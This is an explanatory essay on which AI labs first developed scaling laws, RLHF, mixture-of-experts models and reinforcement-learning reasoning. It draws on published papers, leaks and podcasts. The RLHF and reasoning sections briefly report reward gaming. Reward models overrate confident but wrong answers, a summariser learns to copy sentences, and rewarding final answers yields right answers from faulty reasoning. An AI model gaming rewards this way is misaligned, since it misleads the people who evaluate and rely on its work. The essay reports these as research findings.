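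Early belief in scaling wasn't much of a secret. Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that people widely believed larger models and more data would improve accuracy. A competitor would have wanted the measurements themselves, and OpenAI's paper contains some clues about when they were made. OpenAI trained its models on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to as late as October 2018, so those experiments can't be older than that. OpenAI also says in a footnote that it had completed its work before Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper appeared. If the footnote refers to the first version of that paper, from September 2019, OpenAI had its results about four months before it published them. This rests on OpenAI's own word, but the claim is modest, and it would make the two papers independent discoveries.

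OpenAI released GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. It was probably already planning or training the model when the scaling paper came out that January. If so, OpenAI told its competitors about the law around the time it first relied on the law for a very large model.

Other companies followed the advice in OpenAI's paper, including the part that was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues list five of the largest models of the time, and none was trained on more than 300 billion tokens. The largest, Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, its training took almost 50% more computation than Chinchilla's, but Chinchilla did better on nearly all the benchmarks used to test both. OpenAI's paper probably encouraged other companies to build large models sooner, but it also led them to waste a good deal of computation.

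These models are also the best clue to whether any lab knew the correction before DeepMind published it. A lab that knew would have had good reason to train a smaller model on more text, because the result would be both better and cheaper to run. The developers of GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG therefore probably didn't know when they settled on their designs. DeepMind had validated the correction at scale by training Chinchilla before it published in March 2022.

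There is no comparable evidence for the other leading labs. GPT-4's training ended five months after the DeepMind paper came out, but OpenAI has kept the model's size and amount of data secret. Even if GPT-4 followed the corrected advice, OpenAI could have learned it from DeepMind or found it earlier. Amodei's remarks in late 2024 don't help either. He compared model size, data and training time to ingredients in a chemical reaction that have to increase together. That sounds more like DeepMind's advice than the 2020 paper he co-wrote, but by then the correction had been public for more than two years.

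### Why Baidu did not gain the lead

Baidu published power laws for language models two years before OpenAI's 2020 paper, but later papers tend to give Baidu a minor part. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), for example, describes the Baidu study, by Hestness and colleagues, as an early suggestion of predictable scaling and credits OpenAI with the first systematic observation in language modelling. Amodei also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the 2020 paper was the first to show the pattern for language. OpenAI's paper added laws for model size and computation, measured them on transformers, and gave advice on how to allocate a computing budget. In it, Kaplan and colleagues called the Baidu study and one other paper perhaps the closest earlier work.

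Baidu's results gave it little reason to invest in language. Word prediction had the worst exponent of all the tasks, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. A manager comparing a 39,000-fold increase in data for language with a 10-fold increase for speech would sensibly have funded speech. Speech also suited the company's Silicon Valley lab. Its director, Adam Coates, appeared on a podcast by the startup investor Y Combinator (2017), which described the lab's aim as developing technologies that would affect at least 100 million people. Much of the episode was about turning speech into text and text into speech.

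The technology of 2017 was also an obstacle. Hestness and colleagues kept running out of GPU memory on their largest models, and splitting a model across several chips would have required major changes to their software. Their language models also used designs such as the LSTM, which the transformer was only starting to replace.

Even a lab that trusted the curves had to guess whether a lower loss would make a model more useful. Kaplan and colleagues still listed this as an open question in 2020, and OpenAI built GPT-3 anyway. These explanations for Baidu's choices are inferences from its publications and the technology of the time, not from direct evidence of what its managers knew or discussed.

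Amodei had left Baidu by the time its study came out. He spent a year at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then joined OpenAI. The Baidu paper may have sped OpenAI up very little, because Amodei, who helped guide its scaling research, had already seen the pattern in the speech work.

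## Who used human preference training before ChatGPT?

While Dario Amodei was helping to guide OpenAI's scaling research, he also co-wrote three papers on training AI systems towards outputs that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first came out in June 2017, but RLHF became famous with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By then, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had each trained a large assistant this way and published a paper about it. As far as outsiders know, only OpenAI was selling access to such a model, and it had started two days before ChatGPT's release.

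In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3, a base model, continued the text with three more story assignments. InstructGPT, their version of GPT-3 tuned with human feedback, started telling the story. They chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but GPT-3's customers routinely had the same problem.

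### Comparisons, scores and a penalty

In RLHF, the developer first has a model answer the same request two or more times, and a labeller picks the best answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent numerical scores, though scores would seem more informative than a choice.

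The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict the labellers' choices. It takes in a request and an answer and produces a single number, r. For two answers A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into a ranking. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, as with Elo ratings in chess. For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the labeller chose.

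If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1, so it predicts that a labeller will choose A 73% of the time. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the scores closer together by a larger amount.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward. But the reward model has only learned from the kinds of answers that labellers saw, and it may badly overrate a strange one. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

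R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the request and y is the answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the original model gives it with probability π₀(y|x). The constant β sets how heavily the formula penalizes drifting from the original model. The table applies the formula to two invented answers, with β = 0.1. Whole answers have far smaller probabilities in practice, but the penalty depends only on the ratio between the two models' probabilities.

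| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Probability under the original model | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Probability under the model in training | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Penalty | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Final reward | 1.54 | 1.63 |

The reward model scores A higher than B, but the model in training is now 100 times more likely to write A than the original model was, so B ends up with the higher reward.

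Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave Anthropic's reward models two answers to a question about American presidential elections. One answer admitted ignorance, and the other sounded expert but contained mistakes. The reward models scored the mistaken answer much higher. In another experiment, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and tuned a language model against only one of the two. The two reward models gave the language model similar scores for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning scored it higher than the other did, so some of its apparent improvement was probably specific to that reward model.

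### From video games to customers' requests

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human preference training on Atari games and simulated robots rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the one that looked better. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to reward with a hand-written formula.

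Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) together, so neither company had a head start over the other on the basic method. The idea was older than either company's work on it. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was to make it work with deep networks on much harder tasks. For safety reasons, they wanted a way to tell AI systems what people really want. Researchers now dispute whether this line of work did more harm than good.

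Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models at OpenAI in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a passage. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the tuned model's style to the original's 86% of the time. The method worked less well for summaries. With 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. OpenAI released the code and some of the labels. Outside OpenAI, Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser on a reward learned from human ratings at about the same time.

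In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the improvement came largely from managing labellers better. The OpenAI team gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking whether they agreed with the researchers, which they did 77% of the time. The team then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. Some of the advantage came from longer summaries, but most remained after correcting for length. OpenAI published this dataset of 64,832 comparisons too.

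Ouyang and colleagues extended preference training from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, four to nine at a time. Each ranking of nine answers gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used about 13,000 prompts for the sample answers, 33,000 for the rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

The labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some examples of good answers. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. These figures measure how well a model follows instructions rather than how much knowledge it has. The small model still had less knowledge than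 GPT-3, but it was far better at treating a prompt as a task to carry out.

### What OpenAI's customers were using

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default in its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models. Many outside researchers understandably assumed that OpenAI was now selling models trained with RLHF, and they spent much of 2022 attributing the models' quirks to it.

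OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022) described RLHF as the core technique behind InstructGPT and reported that the models had been in beta for more than a year. But a footnote added that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method. OpenAI later explained that it had fine-tuned them on answers written by people and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Labellers' ratings thus determined which model answers went into the training set, but the models were trained to imitate those answers, without reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues mention in a footnote that OpenAI had trained the first version, from January 2021, only on answers written by people.

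The change came with a model called text-davinci-003. Scale AI, through which OpenAI hired some of its labellers, described it as a "true" RLHF model, unlike text-davinci-002, in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat (2022). A post by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, reproduced in The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*, dates the model to 28 November 2022.

| Date | What customers could use | How OpenAI had tuned it |
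|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | First InstructGPT models, in beta | Imitation of answers written by people |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT as the default | Imitation of human answers and top-rated model answers |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Reinforcement learning from human feedback |

OpenAI had therefore validated RLHF at scale by January 2022, in a model with 175 billion parameters, but apparently didn't deploy it until ten months later. If the technique is defined more broadly, for example as "tuning a model with human judgements", it was deployed in 2021. The distinction is slightly blurred because the top-rated answers came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had been trained with reinforcement learning, customers in early 2022 were already getting some of its benefits indirectly.

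It is harder to say how long OpenAI had RLHF working in large models before announcing it. The InstructGPT paper lists Amanda Askell and Paul Christiano with a note that they did the work while at OpenAI, and by December 2021 Askell was publishing from Anthropic. Some of the project must therefore have been several months old when OpenAI announced it. But Askell and Christiano may have worked only on the earlier stages, so this doesn't establish when the reinforcement learning was done.

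OpenAI learned early that customers liked tuned models. Leike told VentureBeat in January 2022 that about half of the API's traffic was already going through InstructGPT before it became the default. In the same article, Ilya Sutskever said the more aligned models were doing much better "from a simple market perspective". Fortune (2022) reported that beta customers much preferred them, even though they did slightly worse on some academic tests. OpenAI had an interest in praising its own product, but it had also made these models the default for every customer, which would have been odd if customers disliked them.

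### The assistants at Anthropic and DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its first assistant didn't use RLHF. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed a 52-billion-parameter model how a helpful assistant behaves by putting 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. They also trained a model to behave as if the conversations were always there. By December 2021 they had studied reward models and built an interface in which people chose between two answers, so they had most of the parts for RLHF but had not yet trained an assistant with it.

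Four months later, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had trained an assistant on human preferences. They collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness. To collect the harmfulness comparisons, workers tried to provoke the model and marked the worse of two answers. For about five weeks, the team retrained the reward model and the assistant roughly weekly and gave workers the new versions, whose answers were better. Workers preferred the final model's answers to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although Bai and colleagues cautioned against reading much into this. Anthropic published the helpfulness data with the paper.

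In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training a stronger chatbot named Claude. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic*, a TIME profile of the company, that the staff were in awe of it but Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing it. According to the wiki *Timeline of Anthropic*, the company held Claude back because it needed more internal safety testing. Amodei gave a somewhat different reason in podcast remarks that NDTV reported in 2026, saying Anthropic feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

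Amodei gains from this story, since it makes his company look capable and responsible. But the claim that Claude existed by then is easy to believe, because Anthropic had already published in April most of what it needed to build such a model. *Constitutional AI*, a December 2022 paper also from Anthropic, described using RLHF to train helpful assistants as the routine first stage of a newer method. It's much harder to check how good the summer version was, or whether it could have done what ChatGPT did.

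*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant DeepMind built from its Chinchilla model. The team wrote 23 rules, such as a ban on threats, and asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking one rule at a time. They trained one reward model to detect broken rules and others to predict which answers people preferred. Sparrow could also search Google and show the passage that supported its answer.

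People who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. On factual questions, its evidence supported its answer 78% of the time. Both results beat those of the versions without this training, but releasing an assistant whose sources fail to support about a fifth of its factual answers would be risky for a search company. Glaese and colleagues wrote that the rules would need substantial work before real-world use, and DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public.

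Glaese and colleagues note that other large companies hadn't used reinforcement learning to train their chatbots, including LaMDA, built by DeepMind's sister company Google, and Meta's BlenderBot 3. Google asked people to rate LaMDA's answers, but used the ratings for supervised training and choosing among candidate answers. So one part of the same parent company could have validated RLHF at scale while another was building its main chatbot without it.

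The three labs that used RLHF employed many of the same people at different times. Leike was at DeepMind for the 2017 paper and at OpenAI for InstructGPT. Geoffrey Irving worked on the 2019 paper at OpenAI and then on Sparrow at DeepMind. Amodei and Tom Brown worked on the early papers and later co-founded Anthropic. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, this experience would probably have reached its two main rivals.

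### What was still private in 2022

A competitor reading the literature in mid-2022 could have learned nearly everything about human preference training. The basic algorithm had been public for five years, and OpenAI had released code for applying it to language models in 2019. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic had published well over 100,000 comparisons. The training also took little computation for anyone who already had a model like GPT-3. OpenAI put it at less than 2% of the computation used for pre-training.

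OpenAI did not publish its customers' requests, which were probably more valuable than any trick in the algorithm. A university group with the same algorithm but no customers would have had trouble finding out what to train on. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in OpenAI's dataset, while classification and question answering made up only about 18%. Researchers elsewhere were mostly training on public datasets full of classification and question answering, because those tasks are easy to grade automatically. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, for comparison. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

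Engineering experience mattered as well. Training was unstable for reward models with 175 billion parameters, so OpenAI used one with 6 billion. Shuffling all the comparisons together made the reward model memorise them, so the team processed all the comparisons from each ranking together. RLHF also made the language model worse at some older tasks, and mixing in some of the original pre-training text mostly fixed that. Ouyang and colleagues disclosed all of this in March 2022, but anyone copying the method earlier would have needed time to solve each problem.

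Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests but raised the scores of their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on most of them. Few groups outside the large companies could train models of that size. Someone who tried RLHF on a small model in 2021 might reasonably have concluded that it made assistants more polite but less capable, and abandoned it.

OpenAI also knew before anyone else that tuned models sold well, and this knowledge was private for about a year, from the first beta in January 2021 until OpenAI talked to reporters about it in January 2022. But those customers were companies and developers, and no one had tested a free chatbot of this quality on the general public. Even OpenAI seems to have been unsure what would happen. VentureBeat reported on launch day that Sam Altman had introduced ChatGPT as an early demo with many limitations and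 "very much a research release".

None of these papers seems to have had a large effect on other companies at the time. Those companies could have copied the summarisation method from 2020 onwards, or InstructGPT's method from March 2022, but few did. ChatGPT added almost nothing to the published method, but its popularity gave other companies a reason to use that method.

### After November 2022

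Other companies released chatbots within months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, but it had finished the first version the previous summer. The main change in between was its decision to release a chatbot.

Developers without an assistant of their own took a little longer, and they needed a good base model. Meta supplied one in February 2023 when it shared LLaMA with researchers. In April a volunteer project published *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open dataset for training assistants. The paper cites both LLaMA and Anthropic's RLHF paper. In July, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release, Meta released Llama 2, including chat versions trained with RLHF, and described the process in detail. Meta's own chatbot had not used reinforcement learning the previous summer.

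In May 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Small teams that had found RLHF too fiddly could do something similar with ordinary fine-tuning software.

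## Who used mixture-of-experts models first?

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models let a developer add parameters without adding much computation, because each token uses only a small share of them. Google published the modern version of this design in 2017, five years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. Several people have reported that GPT-4 used the design. Smaller companies later built open-weight MoE models, and one of them, DeepSeek, changed the design in ways that may have been new even to the leading labs.

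### How the router works

A transformer is a stack of similar layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token in a layer goes through the same feed-forward network. In some or all layers, an MoE model replaces that network with a set of feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses between them. The developer trains the experts and the router together, without assigning subjects to the experts. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that the experts came to specialise by syntax and meaning.

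Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, give the formulas in a simple form. The router computes a score hᵢ for each of the N experts from the token's internal representation, x. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

pᵢ(x) = e^hᵢ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂ + … + e^h_N)

The model runs only the k experts with the highest weights. The layer's output is the sum of pᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) over those k experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i.

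If four experts get scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, their weights are 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. When k is 2, the layer adds 0.64 times the first expert's output to 0.23 times the second's and doesn't run the other two experts for this token.

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts get more training and improve, so the router picks them even more often. In one of Shazeer and colleagues' experiments, the busiest expert handled about 18 times the average load. When they added loss terms that penalised imbalance, this fell to between 1.1 and 1.5 times, and the model also predicted text better.

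Fedus and colleagues used a single balancing term:

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With perfect balance, the part after α equals 1. If one of four experts gets every token, with an average weight of 0.7, it equals 4 × 1 × 0.7 = 2.8, so training pushes the router to spread the tokens out. They set α to 0.01, which balanced the load without interfering much with learning to predict text.

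DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, it needs about 74 billion FLOP to process a token. A dense model of the same total size would need about 1.3 trillion, or 18 times as much.

All the experts still have to be kept in memory, because the next token may need different ones. Even at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. GPUs are also inefficient on small batches, and if a layer has 64 experts and uses two per token, a batch of 1,024 tokens gives each expert only 32 on average. Shazeer and colleagues got around this by pooling tokens from many chips, which requires fast connections between the chips. A company with thousands of chips and millions of users can do that much more easily than a university group.

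### From 1991 to GLaM

Shazeer and colleagues trace the approach to 1991, and *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) lists the original paper as *Adaptive mixtures of local experts*, by Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton. In most of the work that followed, the mixture was the whole model. In 2013 David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever put several mixtures inside one deep network, and suggested in their conclusion that running only some of the experts could save computation. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI, so at least one person there knew about the technique from the start.

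In 2017, Shazeer's team at Google Brain, which included Hinton, used mixture-of-experts layers to greatly reduce computation. The transformer didn't exist yet, so they placed the experts between LSTM layers. On a standard language-modelling benchmark, their least computationally demanding model beat the best published result with 6% of the computation, when both had made the same number of passes over the data. Their models had up to 137 billion parameters in the experts. They also tried the design on Google's production data for English-to-French translation, where it beat the company's existing system after a sixth of the training time. Google had therefore tested it on a product's data by January 2017, though this doesn't show that the product ever used it.

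Google published three larger versions over the next few years. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) put experts into a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. Making the model 16 times larger meant it took only 3.6 times as much computation to train. Fedus and colleagues then sent each token to one expert instead of two, although Shazeer had thought in 2017 that a router couldn't learn without comparing at least two. They presented their model as a follow-up to OpenAI's scaling laws, reasoning that if larger models learn better, adding parameters might help even when the computation per token stays the same. *GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general language model of the same kind as GPT-3.

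| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShard (June 2020) | 600 billion | 1.5 billion | 22 core-years of training on Google's chips, against 235.5 for the best dense model |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | 1.5 trillion | 1.5 billion | Trained four times faster than T5-XXL, a dense Google model |
| GLaM (December 2021) | 1.2 trillion | 96.6 billion | A third of GPT-3's training energy and about half its computation per token |

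These savings depend a lot on the comparison. Fedus and colleagues' best-known figure is a sevenfold speed-up over a small dense model with the same computation per token. Their small Switch model was only about twice as fast as a larger dense model on the same hardware, reaching a set level of quality in 63 hours instead of 131. GLaM's energy saving comes partly from better chips. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) notes that GLaM trained on Google's TPU v4 chips and GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100s. GLaM's lower computation per token doesn't depend on the chips, and it also scored better than GPT-3 on average across 29 tasks.

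Google also published much of the engineering. Fedus and colleagues released their code and trained models, and explained how to prevent some training failures. For example, one model failed to train when it did all its arithmetic at low precision, but trained normally when only the router used higher precision.

Even so, Google didn't immediately build its main models as MoE models. Its largest language model of 2022, PaLM, was dense. In *The AI Brick Wall*, an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Patel (2023) called it the most advanced dense model publicly described. Fedus and colleagues had blamed the slow adoption of MoE models on complexity, communication between chips and unstable training. By the end of 2021, Google had validated the technique at scale, but there is no public sign that the company had deployed it in a chatbot or similar product.

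### Was GPT-4 a mixture of experts?

In the same January 2023 article, two months before GPT-4 came out, Patel wrote that dense models were approaching a practical limit. He promised to tell subscribers which techniques OpenAI would use in GPT-4 to get past it.

Some outsiders guessed that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model as soon as they saw it. In *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), researchers applied OpenAI's 2020 scaling law to GPT-4's published loss and estimated that a dense model would have needed about 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion tokens. That seemed implausible, so they suggested a model like Google's Switch Transformer, with about 1.1 trillion parameters. The calculation was rough because it assumed that losses on code and ordinary text are comparable, but it shows that mixture-of-experts was an obvious candidate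 for anyone who had read Google's papers.

That June, George Hotz, the founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, made more specific claims in the Latent Space podcast episode *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023). He described GPT-4 as an eight-way mixture with 220 billion parameters in each part. He named no source and, according to Latent Space's transcript, claimed to know only "some rough numbers". He also said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, which isn't how a standard MoE model works. The podcast's notes describe the discussion as mostly rumour.

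Other people in the industry had apparently heard something similar. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software project PyTorch, who wrote that he "might have heard the same" and guessed that such information was being passed around. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4's Secret Has Been Revealed*, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on AI for Bing, had hinted at it a day before Hotz. Parakhin was well placed to know because Bing was already using GPT-4, but it is easy to read too much into his hint.

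Patel and Wong wrote in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (July 2023) that GPT-4 was a sparse model with more than a trillion parameters, and that they had gathered their information from many sources. They also argued that a dense model of that size would be too slow. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory to generate each token, and even eight of Nvidia's newest chips couldn't read a trillion parameters fast enough to produce 33 tokens a second. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. This is a good argument for sparsity if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, but it can't establish the model's size.

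The details of their article soon leaked. As The Decoder summarised them, GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters and 16 experts of about 111 billion each, two of which ran at a time. Hotz had described eight experts of 220 billion each, or 1.76 trillion in total, so the two accounts nearly agree on the total but not on the number of experts. Hotz may have heard a garbled version of the same information, since two experts of 111 billion make 222 billion. In March, Semafor had reported a conflicting figure of one trillion parameters after speaking to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history, as Alan D. Thompson's reference page on GPT-4 notes. It is unclear how many of the eight knew anything about the model's size.

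Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, revived the larger figure in March 2024 when he told an audience that OpenAI's latest model had approximately 1.8 trillion parameters, according to the notes in *NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) took this to mean GPT-4. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) noted that Nvidia's presentation called the model "GPT-MoE". Huang may have known the true figure because Nvidia supplied the chips, or he may have been repeating a number that had been circulating for eight months. He said "apparently" when describing how long the model took to train, which sounds more like second-hand knowledge.

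The claim that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts counts as reported by several sources if at least two of Patel and Wong's many sources had direct knowledge. The exact number and size of its experts are less certain. OpenAI declined to describe the architecture when it released GPT-4 and doesn't appear to have confirmed the reports since.

If they are right, OpenAI had validated the design at scale by August 2022, when it finished pre-training GPT-4. That was eight months after the GLaM paper, and OpenAI must have chosen the design some time earlier. It could have learned what it needed from Google's publications. Fedus and Zoph, who knew the technique well, later joined OpenAI, but probably too late to affect GPT-4's pre-training.

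### What the labs have confirmed since

Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro was a mixture-of-experts model, the first time a leading lab had clearly confirmed that one of its main commercial models used the design. Google didn't disclose the number of parameters or experts.

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight mixture-of-experts models called gpt-oss. This was the first time outsiders could verify that OpenAI used the technique. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active per token. Each of its layers has 128 experts and uses four per token. The release doesn't show how OpenAI had built GPT-4 three years earlier.

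### Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE

Mistral, a French startup, released the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023. It has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, the same number as GShard. It has about 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active per token. The total is less than 56 billion (8 × 7 billion) because the experts share the attention parts of the network. Mistral reported that Mixtral matched or beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on most benchmarks.

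Mixtral came before Gemini 1.5, so if we counted only documented cases, we would credit Mistral, not a leading lab, with the first widely used MoE chatbot. That would probably be wrong, given the reports that GPT-4 was already an MoE model. The mechanism had been public for years, and Mixtral's main contribution was a good model that other developers could run and modify.

DeepSeek changed the mixture-of-experts mechanism to address two problems that Dai, Deng and colleagues identified in *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024). In models with only 8 or 16 experts, each expert has to deal with many unrelated kinds of text, and several experts end up learning the same common knowledge.

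DeepSeekMoE addressed the first problem by cutting each expert into smaller ones and using proportionately more of them per token, which leaves the computation unchanged. With 16 experts and two active, each token has 120 possible combinations. Cutting each expert into four gives 64 experts with eight active, or about 4.4 billion combinations. To address the second problem, the paper added a few shared experts that process every token, so that the others don't each have to learn the basics.

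The 16-billion-parameter DeepSeekMoE model performed about as well as Meta's dense Llama 2 7B with about 40% of the computation. A 2-billion-parameter version matched a GShard-style model whose experts had 1.5 times as many parameters and used 1.5 times as much computation.

The paper's method would have given a developer that still built dense models a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.5. Based on the small test, a lab that already had a GShard-style model would have gained at most 1.5. DeepSeek's early results with a 145-billion-parameter model also favoured its design over GShard's, so the advantage seemed to persist at larger sizes.

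### Were DeepSeek's refinements new to the leading labs?

Dai and colleagues credit the prototype of shared experts to a 2022 paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner. They say the earlier team arrived at it for engineering reasons, whereas their own aim was to make the experts specialise.

Small experts also had a precedent. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues tried as many as 131,072 experts with about a million parameters each. But they used small experts to make the model as large as possible, and didn't test splitting a given model's experts into smaller ones and activating more of them.

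The leaked description of GPT-4 has sixteen very large experts with two active, which is the older arrangement and some evidence that OpenAI was not using DeepSeek's design in 2022. OpenAI could easily have switched by January 2024, but nothing public shows whether it did. Google announced Gemini 1.5 only a month after DeepSeek's paper came out, so it must have settled on the model's design before it could have read the paper. But Google hasn't disclosed how large the experts were or whether any were shared.

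Later models don't settle the question either. Meta describes Maverick, a 2025 Llama 4 model, as having 128 routed experts and one shared expert in each MoE layer, which is much like DeepSeek's design. OpenAI's gpt-oss has many small experts but no shared one. Both companies had had more than a year to read DeepSeek's paper, so they may have copied parts of it, or they may have reached similar designs through their own experiments. Mercer, Spillard and Martin (2025), in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, point to the many MoE papers published during 2024, which make it even harder to trace who learned what from whom.

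OpenAI probably used a mixture of experts more than a year before Mixtral, so a leading lab likely already had the technique when the followers released their models. But Google had published the technique long before, as it had with the transformer. Its papers may have saved both OpenAI and the followers years of work. DeepSeek used Google's GShard as the baseline for its own improvements, and a year later it used the improved design in V3, the base model for R1.

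## Who first trained models to reason with reinforcement learning?

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 largely by rewarding the model for correct answers and letting it work out how to reach them. Researchers at Stanford and DeepMind had published versions of this idea in 2022, and OpenAI released o1-preview, which was trained in a similar way, four months before R1. People still disagree about how much DeepSeek worked out alone. It could have learned from what OpenAI revealed about o1, from the outputs of OpenAI's models, or both.

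### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In March 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford published STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner. Their model wrote a chain of thought for each question in a training set. They kept the chains that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. If the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there, so hard questions produced training examples too. This avoided writing out the reasoning for thousands of questions by hand. They noted that their method comes close to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

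In November 2022, 22 months before o1-preview, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind published tests of reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Using school word problems, they compared rewards for the final answer with feedback on each step. Rewarding only the final answer produced about as many right answers and took less labelling, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. A chain of thought can end in the right answer by luck, for instance when two mistakes cancel out.

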